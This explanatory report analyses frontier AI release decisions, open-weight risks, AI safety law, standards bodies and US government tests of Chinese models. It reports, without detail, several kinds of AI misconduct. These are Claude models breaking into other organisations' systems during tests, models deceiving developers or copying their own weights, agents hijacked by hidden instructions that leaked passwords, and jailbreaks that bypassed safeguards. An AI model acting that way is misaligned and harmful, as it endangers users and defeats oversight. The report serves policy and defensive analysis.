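A simple rule compares the cost of a delay with the harm it would prevent. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a three-month delay would cost $50 million and would give the developer time to fix a weakness that could lead to $20 billion of harm. Delay pays when

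chance of harm × $20 billion > $50 million,

which means when the chance is above 50 million ÷ 20 billion = 0.0025, or 0.25%. A developer could be 99% sure that nothing would go wrong and still have good reason to wait.

The answer changes if the developer has other options. Suppose it could spend $15 million on a limited release to vetted users, which would prevent 70% of the expected harm. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected harm that remains.

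| Chance of harm | Release now | Limited release first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **$10 million** | $18 million | $50 million |
| 0.4% | $80 million | **$39 million** | $50 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $75 million | **$50 million** |

Immediate release is now best below about 0.1%, limited release between about 0.1% and 0.6%, and delay above about 0.6%. At 0.4%, limited release is the best option, and delay is better than releasing the model to everyone.

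Competition changes the calculation because a rival may release a similar model anyway. If the delay would prevent only a fifth of the harm, it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 1.25%. This reasoning is central to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. The argument is stronger when rivals are level than when a company is well ahead, because a leader's delay postpones the danger for everyone.

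The rule depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure directly. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below 0.25% per release would take about 1,200 comparable releases without a disaster. There have been far fewer, and the next model will differ from all of them. Experts can instead estimate the chance of each step of an attack and multiply the estimates, but in the power-company example, disagreement over one step changed the answer tenfold. A range that wide, such as 0.08% to 0.8%, would include all three choices in the table. This is one reason frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which testers can at least check.

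People who agree on the chance of harm might still disagree about whether to release the model, because the developer pays for a delay while the public would suffer most of the harm. Suppose the company could lose at most $2 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers. At a 1% chance of harm, a $50 million delay would save society $200 million on average but save the company only $20 million, so the company would do better financially by releasing the model. It would have a financial reason to wait only if the chance were above 2.5%, ten times the level at which delay starts to benefit society.

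Officials can have the opposite bias, because they would be blamed for a disaster but do not bear the losses from a delay. Some of those losses also fall on the public, for example when a hospital has to wait for a model that could find flaws in its software.

### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. This is especially attractive for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove its filters and refusals.

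The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks it used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It kept the material that teaches general coding. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

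The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still completes about four in five. The previous model scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

This is probably because hacking and ordinary programming use many of the same skills. A model that can trace a fault through a large program to repair it can often work out how to exploit it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Filtering might work better against biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps less with what most customers want.

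Moonshot's stated aim was a modest one, to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It is sensible to ask how much risk a release adds, but the answer depends on which models it is compared with. The most capable hacking models are closed, so their developers can refuse requests and shut accounts. A downloadable model can be less capable than those and still be more useful to a criminal than any other model they could use without restrictions.

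### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. When a company keeps the weights on its own machines, it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Once it publishes them, people can copy and share them, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.

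Forkast notes that the weights of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Users can run them on machines with no internet connection, where the developer cannot see what they do or install a better filter. They can also train the model further, perhaps on the material the developer removed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models.

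Testing a model before releasing its weights therefore has to meet a higher standard than testing a hosted model. The developer needs to know what the model could do with its safeguards removed, and what it might do after other people have spent years improving the tools and prompts used with it. A mistake about published weights can cause harm for as long as the model is useful to attackers, whereas a mistake about a hosted model can cause harm only until the company notices.

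Developers also have more reason to wait before publishing weights, because they can publish them later but can't take them back. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Twelve days is enough to catch an obvious problem, but not to learn much about misuse. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

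Open weights have security benefits too. Moonshot argues that they help more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A power company could do this without sending details of its network to an outside firm. Released weights cannot be recalled, which helps criminals but also means that no supplier or government can take the tool away from a defender.

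### Limited release

A developer that limits a release can still reverse its decision. On 1 September, less than four weeks after warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI by then considered the model to have reached the Critical threshold.

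This arrangement withholds the model's most dangerous use from most customers, who can still have it write software or summarise documents. A small group uses the full version to find and fix flaws. The company can watch a few hundred users much more closely than a few hundred million, and widen access if nothing goes wrong.

Limiting access to chosen testers depends on keeping everyone else out. A criminal might steal a tester's password or find a way around the restrictions on the public version, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Choosing the testers also gives some organisations an advantage, so the criteria for the government's "trusted partners" matter.

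Defenders' head start is also temporary. AISI has estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that holds, early access gives defenders only a few months, and it does little good if they find flaws but don't fix them in that time.

### Withholding a discovery

Test results can themselves be dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

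Anthropic had treated an earlier discovery differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in operation, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now. Criminals therefore had little to gain from the details of the July attacks, and other cryptographers could learn from them.

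Organisations can replace the old methods without knowing exactly what is wrong with them, even though secrecy usually makes flaws harder to fix. They can switch to newer NIST standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

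Withholding the findings allows time for this work, but nobody knows how much. Rivals can learn from the statement that there is something to find, and the statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. Users of the companies' models might also repeat the discovery, so both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

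Because of the secrecy, outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and a bank with a thousand systems to convert cannot tell which are most exposed. If the companies are right that there is no immediate threat to the public, a few months of secrecy while the most important systems switch seems better than publishing a method that attackers could use at once. The case for secrecy will weaken as more systems switch.

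### What the law requires

Until recently, a developer could ignore its own framework without breaking any law. GovAI notes that company frameworks have since become a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act until European technical standards are ready. A company that does not sign the code still has to meet the act's requirements in another way.

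| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Risk framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Give it to the European Commission, and publish a summary where that is needed to assess or reduce risks |
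| Report on a new model | Publish it by the time of release | Normally send it to the Commission by the time of release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also describe their safeguards, their use of outside assessors and their protection of unreleased weights. The law lets each company set its own thresholds. A company is legally bound by the framework it publishes, so it has a reason to promise less. It can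 change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The EU code addresses the decision more directly. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so in Europe it has to consider manipulation even though its own framework leaves out persuasion. Signatories also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This commitment resembles one that Anthropic, another signatory, dropped in February, although Anthropic still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

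The fines would affect a company's decision to very different degrees. A $1 million fine would hardly influence a company if a delay would cost it $50 million, but the European maximum would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover.

Both sets of rules cover actual harm more fully than near misses. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. The EU code is broader because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights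 to another computer. Developers must report such a breach within five days of learning about it, so reporting depends on their monitoring being good enough to detect it.

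## Does it matter which country writes the standards?

Countries vote on the European technical standards that companies are waiting for, but company employees do much of the writing in the committees. International AI standards are written in much the same way. NIST warned in 2019 that some governments use standards to help their own industries, and its testing centre now has orders to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. How much a country could gain from such dominance depends on how the committees work and why anyone follows the standards they produce.

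### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations, JTC 1 is their joint committee on information technology, and SC 42 is the AI subcommittee they set up in 2017. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States.

Suppose Japan wants a standard for testing models that summarise emergency calls. Its national body submits a proposal, and the committee's member countries vote on it over about twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five countries must offer experts, depending on the size of the committee. A working group of these experts then writes a draft and answers countries' comments. This can take several rounds, because the committee seeks consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important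 points.

The draft then goes to a vote of all national members of ISO and IEC. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 committee members vote and nobody else does, a draft with 22 votes in favour and 8 against fails, because it has 73% support but 27% of the votes are against it. Eight countries could therefore block the draft in that vote, but no country can block or impose a draft alone.

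If the experts make technical changes after this vote, a final ballot follows under the same thresholds. ISO and IEC then publish the standard and review it at least every five years. The process typically takes about three years, which is a long time in AI, given that the leading model three years ago was GPT-4.

After publication, each country decides whether to adopt the text as a national standard.

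### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for organisations that build or use AI, came out of this process in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate first defines its scope, such as the team that develops its call summariser. It writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and the effects on people, and considers 38 controls, such as recording where its training data came from. It has to justify any control it leaves out. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

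An outside certifier reads the records and interviews staff. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check every year.

The certifier does not have to test the summariser. If the company decides that one wrong address in fifty is acceptable and documents its reasons, the certifier can question how it reached that decision, but the standard contains no error rate to enforce. A certificate for one team also does not cover the rest of the company.

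Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate in January 2025. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months. A certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for finding and correcting such faults, but not that it will find them quickly.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Governments buy so much that requiring a standard in their contracts can affect a whole market. NIST lists an agreement under which its testing centre helps the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI at the purchasing stage.

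World Trade Organization rules generally require a government to base its technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. A country that ignores an ISO standard may therefore have to justify itself to its trading partners, although the rules make an exception for national security.

The EU's AI Act shows how legislation can give a voluntary standard much more force. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, assesses the results and lists those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements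 it covers.

A company may comply in another way, but it then has to make its own case to the regulator. For some biometric systems, it also has to pay an outside assessor instead of doing the assessment itself. Most companies will therefore probably follow the standards, even though they are formally voluntary.

### Europe's late standards

The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and the main high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Companies would have had to meet the requirements without the standards that explained how.

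*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU responded with Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stayed the same.

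The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained more time. The committee needed that time, but the extension does not guarantee that it will finish. The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so in December 2027 companies could again face duties before the standards are ready.

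The European Commission's experts considered the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for the AI Act because it is about managing risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. The European committee therefore began writing its own quality management standard, although adopting ISO/IEC 42001 could have saved time. Countries that had spent years negotiating the international text found that it did not give their companies the legal presumption of conformity with the Act that they wanted.

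The European process has also drawn complaints about who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Some worked for American firms, including Microsoft and IBM. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters more here than for an ordinary industrial standard because these standards will in practice determine what the law requires.

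### China's standards

In China, the state plays a much larger part. A government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, oversees national committees that include officials, research institutes and companies. The most important one for AI security is TC260, which handles cybersecurity standards. Some standards are compulsory, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. Others are officially only recommended, but regulators use them when deciding whether a company may offer a service.

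Unlike NIST's framework, TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, include pass marks. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When people check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

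These numbers make the rules easy to check, but whether a model passes depends on what counts as an acceptable answer. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass by refusing political questions that a European tester would expect it to answer.

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than a standard. Its second version, from September 2025, sorts risks into flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and wider effects on society. It covers loss of human control and AI help with biological or chemical weapons, so Chinese and Western experts worry about many of the same dangers.

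On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems. The 2024 requirements focus on training data and checks before a service launches. Standards for a system's whole life would also have to cover updates, monitoring and withdrawal from use.

### Comparing results across borders

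Even countries that agree on what to test may get different results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run joint exercises since November 2024 to find out why.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and looked at how small differences in method affected the results. Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, in which institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, but so did the reliability of the automatic grader, so a difference between a model's English and Telugu scores could come partly from the grading. Literal translation was also a problem, because a prompt that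 describes a familiar crime in one country may make little sense in another.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The institutes focused on problems with the test methods rather than on ranking the models, because they had too little experience testing agents to trust a ranking.

These exercises show that laboratories need not only a shared document but also practice grading the same answers and comparing their judgements. China is not a member of the network, so the members' agreed methods may have little influence there, even though members often want to compare Chinese models with American ones.

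### Does leading bring an advantage?

A country might gain from writing standards in several ways. The simplest is market access, since firms that already comply can sell at once while foreign rivals redesign their products.

Companies can earn royalties when a standard requires their patented inventions. Makers of 5G phones, for example, have to pay the owners of the patents that the 5G standard relies on. The American company Qualcomm earned more than $5 billion from licensing in its 2024 financial year. But the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess risks and keep records, which doesn't generate patent royalties. Patents would matter more in a standard for compressing AI models or exchanging data between them.

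Standards can also spread values. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were helping to shape face recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. A standard that treats constant public surveillance as a normal use could influence what those governments buy.

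Committee rules make such advantages harder to get. In 2003 China ordered that wireless devices sold there use a Chinese security method called WAPI, but suspended the order the next year under American pressure. China also proposed WAPI as an international standard, but in 2006 the members of ISO and IEC voted it down and approved a rival method developed mainly by Western companies.

A country may not benefit from winning international approval for its standard. The ITU accepted TD-SCDMA, a Chinese-backed technology for third-generation mobile phones, in 2000, but hardly any operators outside China used it.

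It is also hard to say which country is leading. When SC 42 began work, its chairman was an employee of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, while ANSI, the American standards body, ran its secretariat. Either country could have been called the leader, depending on which role was counted. Experts also often represent the interests of their employer, which may have customers in both countries. China has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, so American and Chinese companies can follow the same text.

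Companies can also set a standard without a committee. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months because it was useful and free, whereas an ISO working group would probably not have moved past a first draft in that time.

A congressional investigation into Chinese AI gives further reason to think that products matter more than standards committees, because its explanations for the spread of Chinese technology don't depend on China having written the standards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were widely used across the American economy because they were low-cost, performed near the frontier and were easy to adapt. It compared them with Huawei's network equipment, which some carriers, mostly small and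 rural ones, kept buying after a 2012 security warning because it was affordable and worked.

The case that writing standards gives a country an advantage is therefore strongest where products have to work together, where patents cover the required technology, or where a standard becomes law in a large market. Most of SC 42's work so far is on terms, management and testing, where countries have less to gain from writing the standards. A country that stays away still takes a risk, because it loses the chance to object to a draft that favors its rivals.

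Semafor cites a Reuters report that the White House is drafting plans to make countries choose between the United States and China in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework. If access to American technology depended on that choice, a standard's origin would matter even if its contents were harmless.

### American tests of Chinese models

A government can also influence what the world buys by publishing test results. NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed.

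NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested whether attackers could take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those based on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent out deceptive emails and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

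DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that such results depend heavily on language. Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem.

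For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger and newer model, CAISI estimated how far China was behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the centre estimated the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, as Keller and colleagues had done. A lead of 400 points on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a given task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 was similar to GPT-5, a model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

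| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving programs to another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Average of the other six | 92% | 87% | 88% |

V4 slightly outscores Opus 4.6 on average across the other six benchmarks, so the estimated gap between them comes from the first three rows. Brand and Lambert (2026) criticise all three in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest, kept the programming test private, and scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. It also used a simple set-up instead of the coding tools that models train with, which may have hidden some of their ability.

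Still, there is good reason to give those three tests extra weight, because most of the others are nearly saturated and two of the three use questions that are not public, which makes contamination less likely. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about the result. Brand thinks open models are closer behind the leading closed ones than Lambert does.

CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, whereas the most capable models did so in about 20. By the rule of three, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 7%. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The institutes published these findings a week after the model's launch and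 before the planned release of its weights, when a warning could be most useful.

### Did the tests serve trade policy?

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models with few restrictions, thinks CAISI's first DeepSeek report was protectionist. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls it "a policy document designed to discourage adoption of Chinese AI models". He points out that CAISI found no backdoor, and that someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own computer sends no data to China. He also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and did not test American models for American bias.

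The way politicians used the report supports part of his case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the findings would help pass a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The report itself was more careful. MeriTalk quotes its warnings that the measurements had known limitations and that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

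Hartford is right that a test of American bias is missing. The gap will probably last, because CAISI's mandate calls for a search for foreign influence only in adversaries' models. But his defence of local use is incomplete, because an agent on a user's own computer can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send out the user's passwords, even if the model never contacts its developer. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was also open, but one model is too few to show how much of the difference came from openness rather than nationality.

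The later reports are harder to explain as trade promotion. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model may be harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. CAISI used separate practice tasks to choose the most effective of 31 known attacks against each model, so the test did not favour models that happened to resist one particular attack.

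CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results, so it could not keep only those that made V4 look bad. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

Outside estimates of the gap are similar to CAISI's. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Estimates differ more on the trend. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while independent measurements show a fairly constant one. An official deciding on export controls should therefore trust CAISI's estimate of the gap's size more than its claim that the gap is growing.

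China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has accused Washington of "politicizing and instrumentalising technology and trade" by threatening sanctions on Chinese companies for allegedly copying American models. That complaint wasn't about CAISI's tests, but CAISI's findings will be easy to dismiss abroad because it also has orders to secure American dominance. Testing with AISI makes the findings harder to dismiss, and publishing the same security tests for American models would also help.

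Faster reports could contain weaker evidence. Huxiu's *US Hawks' Report Makes Rare Admission of Losing on Two Fronts* (2026), a Chinese translation of work by the Center for a New American Security, describes a proposal that the Commerce Department assess the security risks of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The Chinese editors' introduction treats the report's security concerns as a way to lobby for suppressing China. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and the quick test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. A three-day deadline would leave time to give a useful warning about an obvious danger, but probably not to run the checks that make CAISI's better reports hard to dismiss.
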